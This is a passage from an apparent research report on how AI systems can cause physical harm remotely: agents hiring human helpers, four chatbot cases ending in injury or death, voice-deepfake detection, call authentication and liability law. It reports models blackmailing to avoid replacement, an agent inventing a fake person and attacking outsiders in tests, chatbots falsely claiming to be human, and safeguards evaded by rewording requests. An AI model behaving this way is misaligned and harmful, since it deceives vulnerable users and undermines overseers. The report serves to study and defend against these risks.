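Suppose a café owner tells an agent to spoil a rival café's opening day. The agent hires one person to print a notice reading "Opening postponed to Monday", another to tape it to the rival's door at eight in the morning, and a third to photograph the street at noon so that the agent can count the customers. Printing the notice and photographing the street wouldn't seem suspicious. Taping the notice to the door seems innocent only if the helper believes the rival café's owner ordered it, so the agent has to lie, and the lie fails if that owner opens the door.

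Splitting a plan among workers therefore hides the preparations better than it hides the act that reaches the victim. Spying is an exception, because the harm comes from combining what the workers report. In the JURIST scenario, several workers each report one small fact about where a person goes during the day, and only the agent and its operator see the complete routine. None of the workers has to touch or approach the victim.

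Agents would find it easy to write and send out hundreds of such errands, but harder to get them all done. If each of the three helpers in the café plot had an 80% chance of turning up on time, all three would do so only 51% of the time. Hiring two people for each errand would raise that to 88%, but three more people would then have seen part of the plan and kept the messages. The parcel that waited for days in San Francisco suggests that 80% is too high.

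### What stands in the way

Suspicion deters fewer workers than one might hope. The February listings had a median of 29 applications, but a request to create email accounts in bulk received 87 and one for help with login codes received 79. Some applicants may not have read the details, and applying doesn't mean they completed the job. But iProfesional reports that someone in Porto did accept €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why. The walk was harmless, and a person who agrees to it might still refuse to tape a notice to a stranger's door.

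Identity checks on the site mostly protect the client. The homepage invites clients to check a worker's verification before hiring, and 31% of the tasks in the May audit required workers to prove who they were. Workers may see only a client's display name, which can change. One account in the February data used three names, including "Claude". The site can refuse people. The lawyer writing in JURIST registered from Iran and was told that tasks were not available there. But in February the site left up a request for as many as 100 accounts with shared passwords.

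Card and bank payments leave better evidence than payments from an anonymous wallet. If one account paid for several errands, an investigator who finds one errand can use the account to find the others. A client that never pays leaves no payment trail. One of the February researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did so, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. The client got what it wanted before the site held any money for that worker.

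The operator is often the easiest person to trace, because somebody had to give the agent its account and its means of payment. Tracing the operator helps most in the automated case, where the operator chose the harmful goal. It helps less when the agent acts unprompted, because the operator may learn of the errands only afterwards, but the operator can still read the logs and switch the agent off.

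An agent might also try to blackmail people into running errands, but there is no known case of an AI forcing someone to act as its courier. Models have attempted blackmail in simulations, but they did so to prevent their own replacement. An agent would seldom have a good reason to coerce someone into a task, because hiring someone is cheap (the median price of a task in February was $25) and a person who has been threatened has a much stronger motive to call the police than one who has been paid.

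## Chatbot conversations that ended in physical harm

Four cases from 2021 to 2025 involve people who had only been talking to a chatbot, unlike RentAHuman workers, who know that a client wants something done. One person carried a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle, one had a fatal fall on his way to meet a woman who did not exist, and two died by suicide. There is no sign that anyone set up the chatbots to hurt these people.

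A judge examined the Windsor case in detail, and a journalist obtained the chat transcript in the second case. The two suicides are known mainly through lawsuits, and the families' claims have not been tested at trial.

### Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when ordered to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account of the case, written by the judge after he heard six days of psychiatric evidence.

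Chail joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December 2021 and named his companion Sarai. By then his plan was months old. He had applied for military and police jobs earlier that year, partly to get close to the royal family, and had bought the crossbow on 9 November.

He told the chatbot on 5 December that he was an assassin, and on 17 December that his purpose was to kill the Queen. It replied "That's very wise" and assured him he would be able to do it, according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. When he asked on 22 December whether he could act sooner than planned, it reassured him again.

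But when Chail wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, the chatbot answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave up the plan because of it. Hilliard accepted that explanation, so the chatbot seems to have both encouraged Chail and helped to stop him.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but one on each side thought the chatbot might have influenced him. One, who was treating him, thought loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence but had first thought of killing the Queen before he was ill. He sentenced Chail to nine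 years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, so the court did not have to decide whether the app was safe.

### Thongbue Wongbandue's journey to New York

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. The friend, whom his family had never heard of, was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

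The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot began to flirt. When it said it had feelings for him, he suggested they wait and meet first. The chatbot offered to visit him that weekend, but he proposed going to see it instead. He asked several times whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL" and gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

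Meta put a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the name in small type, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Even a user who noticed the label might have doubted it, because the chatbot repeatedly claimed to be real.

Wongbandue's wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. He fell while hurrying to the station in the dark and died three days later, on 28 March.

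Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to users that they were real people. Nothing in its more than 200 pages of internal rules restricted chatbots from making such claims or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the rules, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children, but it still allowed such role play with adults. The Reuters investigation of Meta later won a Pulitzer Prize, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026).

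### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the founders of its app Character.AI, and Google. The app lets people talk to invented personas. Garcia alleged that a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her son shortly before his death (Reuters, *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide*, 2026). In written evidence to a US Senate committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to the app's design, including a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

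Character Technologies replied that it cared deeply about users' safety. In court, the defendants argued that chatbots deserve free-speech protection under the US First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, although she accepted that users have a right to receive it.

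In a ruling like this one, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the case to continue. Conway therefore did not decide what the chatbot had done to Setzer, though news reports sometimes present her ruling as a finding that the company was responsible.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not immediately disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it. Duffy's CNN article *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled with other families. The case did not go to trial, so there is no finding on whether the messages contributed to Setzer's death.

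### Gavalas v. Google

The most extreme claims appear in a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google on 4 March 2026. His son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of intensive conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. Gavalas alleges that Jonathan spoke to the chatbot aloud as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (Fortune, 2026).

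The lawsuit alleges that Gemini gave him missions. On 29 September the chatbot allegedly told him to drive to a storage facility near the airport, intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. He went there armed, but no truck came and he left. The complaint also says he sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate. International Business Times UK reports that the chatbot claimed to have found the plate in a database, which did not exist, and connected the car to the supposed operation.

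If that exchange took place, it may have mattered more than general encouragement. Someone who suspects he is imagining a conspiracy can look for outside evidence, and here the chatbot supplied some. The criminals who targeted Arup and the Mythos 5 agent that invented Lena Brandt also gave their targets false confirmation, but they did so to further a goal.

Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Transcripts reviewed by the Wall Street Journal show that Gemini gave these reminders and then resumed the scenarios, according to Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint also alleges that Jonathan's account triggered 38 internal flags for sensitive topics and that no one intervened.

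In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint is framed as a claim about faulty design but objects to the chatbot's words. The argument matters because, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway had allowed Garcia's product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google filed a further brief in July, arguing that nobody can sue over a "hazard" found in words and ideas. The request to dismiss was still undecided at that point.

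### Whether the software aimed at harm

All four conversations took place through a remote channel, but not all of them meet the other criteria for a disembodiment attack. Chail physically injured nobody, and the AI's part was probably too small to qualify because he had the plan and the weapon before he started using the chatbot. Wongbandue's case qualifies because he was harmed after the chatbot posed as a woman, suggested that they meet and gave him an address. The Gavalas case would also qualify if the complaint is accurate. Garcia's case remains uncertain because it was settled.

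A conversation that passes the tests may still not be an attack, because the word suggests that somebody or something is trying to hurt the target. Nobody can inspect a chatbot's thoughts, if it has any, but its behaviour can give clues. A system trying to cause harm would probably keep steering the conversation towards it, return to the subject after the user moved away from it, and avoid messages that might make the user stop.

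The recorded conversations fit this description poorly. Chail's chatbot told him that his purpose was to live, which it had no reason to do if it wanted him to kill the Queen. Gemini's referrals to a hotline would have worked against any aim of harming Jonathan Gavalas, unless they were a disguise, and there is no evidence that they were. Big sis Billie had nothing to gain from an old man going to "123 Main Street", which looks like a placeholder address.

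A simpler explanation is that the software continued the story it was in. Developers train companion chatbots to stay in character and to please the user. A romance naturally leads to a meeting, and a spy thriller to a mission. When Chail spoke about his purpose, admiration fit the story, and when he spoke about dying, concern did. Gemini's reminders reportedly described the exchange as role play, so the chatbot may have treated the missions as fiction that both sides understood. If so, the danger came from a mistake about what was real, which could badly hurt someone even if the software had no wish to hurt them.

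Meta's chatbots did show a steady tendency towards romance. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly refused, and they often suggested meeting in person without being asked, so Wongbandue's conversation was not a freak result. The tendency suited Meta, whose current and former employees told Horwitz that its chatbot rules reflected an emphasis on keeping users engaged. Meta could have foreseen that some confused person would accept an invitation to meet. This is a serious criticism of the design, but it does not show that anyone wanted Wongbandue hurt.

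Researchers could test for steering more directly with the method AISI used with the Mythos 5 agent. They would restart a chatbot from the middle of a real transcript, have a simulated user hesitate or change the subject, and count how often the chatbot returned to the dangerous plan. A high count would show that the chatbot was leading the user toward danger rather than just going along, though it would not prove a motive.

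Intent can also come from the user. A widow is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If she is right, the product's safeguards failed gravely, but the gunman had his own purpose and was physically present, so the attack was not remote.

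### What the conversations caused

A chatbot conversation can cause physical harm even if the chatbot had no aim. The usual question is whether the person would have done the same thing without the conversation, and the answer differs between the cases.

| Person | Reason to think the chatbot mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chail | He told a psychiatrist that joining Sarai in the afterlife was a large part of his motivation | He had already planned the attack and bought the crossbow |
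| Wongbandue | He knew nobody else in New York and kept asking whether the woman was real | The chatbot caused the journey, but an accident caused the death |
| Setzer | His mother alleged that the chatbot encouraged him shortly before he died | He was already struggling with his mental health, and no court tested the claim |
| Gavalas | The complaint describes specific instructions and a journey that followed them | The complaint is one side's selection from two months of conversation |

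The chatbot is most clearly linked to Wongbandue's journey. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real, and the transcript supports her. His death is less directly linked to the chatbot, since he could have fallen on any evening walk. The OECD page, a machine-written summary, nevertheless lists a fatality among the "direct harms" that Reuters revealed. Anyone who counts cases from such summaries will miss the difference between the chatbot's link to the journey and its link to the death.

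Most of these people were already ill, confused or in distress, which weakens the case that a similar conversation would affect an ordinary user. Their distress may also have led them to use the chatbot, rather than resulted from it, because lonely and unwell people have more reason to seek out an artificial companion. The chatbots may still have contributed to the harm. A person with delusions may get through a bad month if friends disagree with him and get much worse if his closest companion agrees. A victim's vulnerability is no reason to exclude a case from the study of remote harm, since human fraudsters also look for people who are lonely or confused.

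There is little evidence on how far these effects would extend to healthy adults, because the persuasion experiments lasted minutes or days, while Gavalas's conversations lasted about two months.

### How often such conversations happen

Lawyers and journalists choose cases selectively. A lawyer needs a client who can sue, a company that can pay and messages that will shock a jury, while a reporter needs a family willing to talk. Both will pass over someone who told a chatbot about a crisis, got a hotline number and called it. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) lists several lawsuits over suicides and delusions, including one that blames ChatGPT for a murder-suicide, but we can't tell from a list of lawsuits how such conversations usually end.

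Some cases may also go unreported. Wongbandue's family discovered Big sis Billie only because they looked through his phone the day after he fell. If they had been unable to unlock it, his death would have looked like an ordinary accident. Other families may never read the conversations, or may prefer not to make them public.

The number of users makes a few striking cases even harder to interpret. Worldwide, roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, over 90,000 of the more than one billion people who use AI would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used a chatbot in their last weeks. A handful of lawsuits therefore cannot show that chatbots raise the risk. But a 1% increase would mean about 900 more deaths a year, and it would be unlikely to show up in national statistics.

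In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people. These estimates depend on how OpenAI defines and detects the signs, and they do not measure how often ChatGPT made matters worse.

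Anthropic researchers came closer to measuring the chatbot's contribution. They used software to screen about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and reported in January 2026 that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The researchers could read the conversations but could not follow the users afterwards, so they could assess only the potential for distortion. Users of a general assistant may also differ from people who choose an app for romantic companions.

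To find out whether chatbots cause more crises than they prevent, researchers would need to link conversations to what happened to users afterward, or study a sudden change in access. Character.AI announced such a change in October 2025, a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. A study could compare 17-year-old users with 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Deaths are too rare for a comparison within one app to be informative, so the study would have to count something more common, such as emergency department visits. It would also have to account for teenagers who moved to another chatbot.

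## How well detection, verification and law work

Synthetic speech detectors are the defence that researchers have tested most often. Their accuracy ranges from almost perfect to no better than guessing, depending mainly on where the recordings come from.

### Detectors in the laboratory and on real recordings

A detector scores how likely each recording is to be synthetic and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices flagged. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

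The usual laboratory tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The main test in the latest edition, ASVspoof 5, has 680,774 recordings, with fakes made by 16 methods absent from the official training data. The best entry in the 2024 challenge had an equal error rate of 2.59%. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report 0.14% for a detector sold by Neural Defend, the company they work for. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% for another detector, whose error ranged from 0.5% to 7.7% depending on how the fake was made.

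Detectors usually do worse on recordings from sources they weren't trained on. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected real and fake speech of 180 public figures from seven social platforms, in 14 languages. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) made fakes with ten mostly recent generators, then added noise, compression and other everyday changes. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for open models on In-the-Wild, an older English collection of celebrity deepfakes.

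| Recordings | Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M | 0.14% |
| In-the-Wild | Best open model in *DetectZoo* | 1.20% |
| VoxENES | Best of eight existing detectors | 29.0% |
| ML-ITW | Best of eleven existing detectors | 40.5% |
| ML-ITW | ARCAS 290M | 11.1% |

Training data explains part of the difference. One detector that Li and colleagues tested had an error of 0.15% on an older ASVspoof test and 49.4% on their social-media recordings. Training the same design on more varied speech reduced the error on those recordings to 27.7%. The original version had probably learned quirks of particular generators and recording conditions, which were of little use for detecting other fakes. Some of the remaining error may come from mislabeled clips. Li and colleagues classed some clips as fake because the words were clearly out of character for the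 speaker, and although they left out doubtful cases, they could not confirm every label.

Calls add another difficulty, because conferencing software suppresses noise and compresses speech, which can erase the traces that detectors rely on. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent recordings through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original recordings had an error of 5.4% on such recordings and 13.8% on transmitted ones. Training it on matched pairs of original and transmitted recordings cut the error on transmitted ones to 6.8%, so developers can fix much of this problem if they collect such pairs.

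A criminal can also play a voice clone through a loudspeaker next to a phone. ARCAS caught 99.8% of one set of fakes from the original files, but only 58% from recordings of those files played aloud. When less than a tenth of a clip was synthetic, it caught about 4% of the fakes in one test and 2% in another. IBM's audio-jacking demonstration would create this kind of mostly genuine recording, because it replaced only the sentence containing an account number. A detector that scored each sentence separately might do better than one that scored the whole call at once.

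Buyers can compare audio deepfake detectors on a leaderboard run by Podonos, a company that tests voice software and keeps the correct answers secret. According to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, sellers routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own tests. Scores on the leaderboard vary much more. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) lists the October 2026 scores of 28 systems, 13 of which exceeded 95% accuracy. ARCAS came first with 99.93%. Pindrop's detector flagged 6.2% of real voices as fake and missed 3.7% of fakes, Hive's missed 30.5% of fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of real voices.

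These scores are better evidence than a seller's own test, but they have limits. Most sellers run their detectors themselves, submit the answers and see the result before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may stay private. The clips are in English and average about five seconds, and the real ones come from standard research collections. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the clips but had not published results for them by the October release.

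### What an alarm is worth

Because cloned calls are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false, and so can most of a human listener's suspicions. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. A detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 calls. It raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms are true. The table repeats the calculation with ARCAS's error rates on two sets of recordings.

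| Error rates used | Clones caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (95% caught, 2% false alarms) | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| ARCAS on the Podonos clips (almost 100%, 0.1%) | About 100 | About 100 | About half |
| ARCAS on social-media recordings (79%, 4.3%) | 79 | About 4,300 | 1.8% |

The bank should therefore not block a caller or accuse them of fraud because of an alarm alone. But an alarm does justify a quick extra check, since in the illustration it raises the chance that the caller is a clone from 0.1% to 4.5%. An alarm is much stronger evidence when combined with what the caller asks for. Suppose 80% of cloned callers ask to send money to a new account, compared with 1% of genuine callers, and the detector is equally accurate whatever the request. About 76 clones and 20 genuine callers would then both trigger an alarm and make that request,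 so 79% of these callers would be clones. Holding those 96 payments for checking would inconvenience only 20 genuine customers.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the detector's headline score. The equal error rate assumes that the threshold is set using the correct answers, which a bank doesn't have for future calls. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with a laboratory error of 0.21% and applied its laboratory threshold to the In-the-Wild recordings. The detector missed almost no fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, even though its equal error rate on the same recordings was only 11.2%.

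Zhou and Wang then adjusted the detector's threshold using the new recordings without their labels, which reduced the share of genuine speech it rejected to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same adjustment made the detector accept everything. They tested only one detector, but the result gives banks good reason to test any product on their own calls before relying on it.

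### What a signed call proves

A phone company can also check the number a call comes from, whatever the voice sounds like. In the United States, it does this with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the system in detail. The caller's provider attaches the number, a grade and a digital signature to the call. The recipient's provider then uses a public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the information on the way.

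An A grade means the signing provider knows the customer and vouches for their right to use the number. A B means the provider knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C shows only where the call entered the provider's network. No grade indicates who is speaking, whether the voice is synthetic or whether the caller is honest, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A.

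The system works only on internet-based phone networks, and many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls received by the company's customers were signed, including 33.8% with an A. According to TNS (2026), which like TransNexus sells services against unwanted calls, 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers carried a verified signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

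A call's grade gives some indication of whether it is a robocall (an automated mass call). TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, so an A from a careless provider is little evidence that a call is legitimate. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* describes falling confidence in A grades. In May 2026, the FCC proposed writing the requirements for each grade into its rules and closing several exemptions.

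STIR/SHAKEN helps most against a criminal who fakes a relative's number as well as the relative's voice. Even then, a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud because 45% of calls have none. STIR/SHAKEN would have done little for Jennifer DeStefano, who knew her call came from an unfamiliar number, and it doesn't cover the Signal and WhatsApp messages used to impersonate American officials.

### Checking through another channel

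Instead of judging whether a voice is real, the person who answers can hang up and call the relative, bank or colleague on a number they already have. This works even against a perfect clone, because the criminal controls the incoming call but usually not the other person's phone. A number supplied by the caller is not safe to use, since it may belong to the fraudster.

Calling back fails if the real person doesn't answer, or if the criminal controls the victim's phone. Android malware called FakeCall, for example, redirects calls meant for a bank to the attackers. Calling from a second phone is safer in that case.

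A family password works when nobody can reach the relative. The family agrees on a word in person and asks for it whenever a call involves money or danger. Neither a recording nor a live impostor who hasn't learned the word can supply it. But the word is useless if a frightened parent forgets to ask for it, or accepts the excuse that the child is too upset to remember. If the family emails the word, an intruder or an AI agent with access to the mailbox could find it. A question about a shared experience is a reasonable substitute, as the Ferrari executive showed, provided the answer isn't online.

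Companies can require two people to approve a large payment. Suppose a good impostor deceives each approver 30% of the time. If the approvers check independently, the impostor deceives both only 9% of the time. If both attend the same fake video meeting, the impostor could deceive both close to 30% of the time, because they rely on the same evidence. At least one approver should confirm the request through a separate channel. This would probably have exposed the Arup fraud before the money was sent. The maintainer who refused the Mythos 5 agent's code provided a similar barrier, since the change could not enter the project without approval.

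Verification routines such as family passwords and callbacks have much less experimental support than detectors. No trial appears to have measured how often families remember to use a password under stress, or how often employees skip a callback when a supposed executive is impatient. The case for these routines rests on how the attacks work and on a few known successes. A rule to verify every large payment should be easier to follow than advice to check suspicious ones, because an employee can apply it without suggesting that the boss is an impostor.

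### Safeguards at model and voice companies

Companies that run AI models can train them to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close abusers' accounts. Voice-cloning companies can also ask for proof that the speaker agrees, for instance by having the speaker read a random sentence aloud. But when Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no technical check to stop users from cloning someone's voice without permission. Some only asked the user to tick a box.

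The internet-security specialist Eric Rescorla argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that safeguards cannot keep sophisticated users from misusing AI. Users of a company's service can often get round its refusals by rewording a request. For example, researchers obtained a phishing email by asking a model to continue a novel about a very convincing ticket salesman. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Versions with the refusals removed are already widely available, and no company can recall a model after releasing it. Rescorla concludes that safeguards will at best push determined attackers towards open models that are slightly behind the leading ones, so policy should concentrate on limiting the damage.

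The argument is strong for voice fraud, which doesn't need the best model and can be done with free tools like the one Eric Lawrence tried. But it is a weaker reason to give up on safeguards, because many criminals are unsophisticated and a refusal or a closed account slows them down. Rescorla accepts this for sexually explicit fakes, and he thinks restrictions on mainstream services could substantially reduce their volume.

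His argument also assumes a user who wants to cause harm. When nobody has asked the agent to cause harm, the operator has no reason to remove its safeguards, so the developer's training can do much more than it can against a determined criminal with a downloaded model. In AISI's simulations, for example, Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, though they also recognised more often that they were being tested.

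Watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark content as AI-made, have the same weakness as filters. Rescorla points out that people have already removed some, and that open models can produce content without any. A watermark can help a company recognise what its own product made, but a missing watermark doesn't show that a voice is human.

### Identifying agents and proving personhood

Some proposals would make AI agents identify themselves. Under one scheme, Web Bot Auth, an agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the site checks the signature against a published key. A fuller version would link each agent to a responsible operator. That could have helped Scott Shambaugh, who had no way to find out who was running the agent that attacked him. But an agent that wants to pass as human can leave the signature out. Agent identification therefore works only where a platform requires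 all users to prove either that they are a person or that they run a registered agent.

In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before, using an identity document, a meeting or a biometric scan, and gives them a digital credential. Cryptography can let the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. If each credential allows only one account per site, a single user can no longer pose as many people. Such a rule could have stopped the Mythos 5 agent from inventing Lena Brandt to vouch for its code.

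Credentials would do less against ordinary fraud, because human criminals can get their own. Other people may sell or lend theirs, and hundreds of thousands have signed up to RentAHuman, which suggests that an AI agent could find a willing lender. A credential shows only that a person enrolled at some point, so it can't confirm that a person is typing now.

The main objection is privacy. A careless design could let issuers and websites link everything a person does online, which would endanger whistleblowers, dissidents and anyone else with a good reason to stay anonymous. Cryptography can reduce this risk, but it cannot stop a government from demanding the enrolment records or an issuer from refusing people without identity documents. Biometric systems add another risk, because people cannot replace an iris scan if it leaks. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans irises to issue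 such credentials and has repeatedly clashed with privacy regulators. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected there without valid consent.

Rescorla prefers a narrower approach for calls, in which people identify themselves by name only when it matters, for example with a digital driving licence, and otherwise stay anonymous. Few people have such licences yet, and a caller can say they lost their phone to explain why they can't show one.

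### Rules on voices, manipulation and disclosure

Fraud, blackmail and threats were crimes long before AI, so new laws mostly add duties for callers, phone companies and developers. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one, and recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling clearly covers automated calls that use a cloned voice, but it is less clear whether it covers a person speaking live through voice-conversion software.

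In January 2024, weeks before the ruling, political consultant Steve Kramer arranged thousands of calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC fined him $6 million for faking the caller's number, not for the synthetic voice. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and given them an A grade, paid $1 million to settle. A jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges in June 2025. Regulators could act because Kramer and Lingo were both in the United States and easy to identify, which is rarely true of those behind overseas scams.

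Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that do this by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. A harmful effect is enough, so a regulator would not have to prove that the company intended harm. This could matter if a companion chatbot persuaded a confused user to travel. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no fine for manipulation under the Act appears to be public.

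The EU AI Act's disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. Providers of AI generators must also mark the output in a form that software can read. EU lawmakers agreed to give providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so there has been almost no time to see whether companies comply.

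Requiring AI systems to disclose that they are machines may protect people less than lawmakers hope. Many of ViKing's volunteers apparently gave it secrets even though they recognised it as a machine, and criminals won't comply anyway. The requirement is more useful against legitimate companies, whose chatbots can no longer lawfully tell European users that they are human.

### Who pays for what an agent does

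An AI agent is not a legal person, so a victim has to sue a human or a company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

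Even without that defence, a victim usually still has to show that the operator or developer was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. This is easier in the automated case. In the unprompted case, an operator might have argued in 2025 that nobody could expect a coding agent to attack a stranger, but the publicity about Shambaugh and the AISI test has made that argument much weaker. Criminal liability is harder to establish because serious offences generally require intent or recklessness, and an operator who only failed to supervise an agent may have had neither.

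New EU rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so they could apply to a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions. They do not cover purely financial losses, so a victim could not use them to recover savings sent to a fraudster.

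Victims of fraud may have a better chance of getting money from a bank than from an AI company. American law generally protects consumers when a thief makes a transfer without permission, but not when the victim is deceived into making the payment. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims of such deception up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a reason to delay a suspicious payment, whether or not anyone can prove that the voice was synthetic. The scheme covers only bank transfers, so it would not have helped someone like Sharon Brightwell, who handed cash to a courier.
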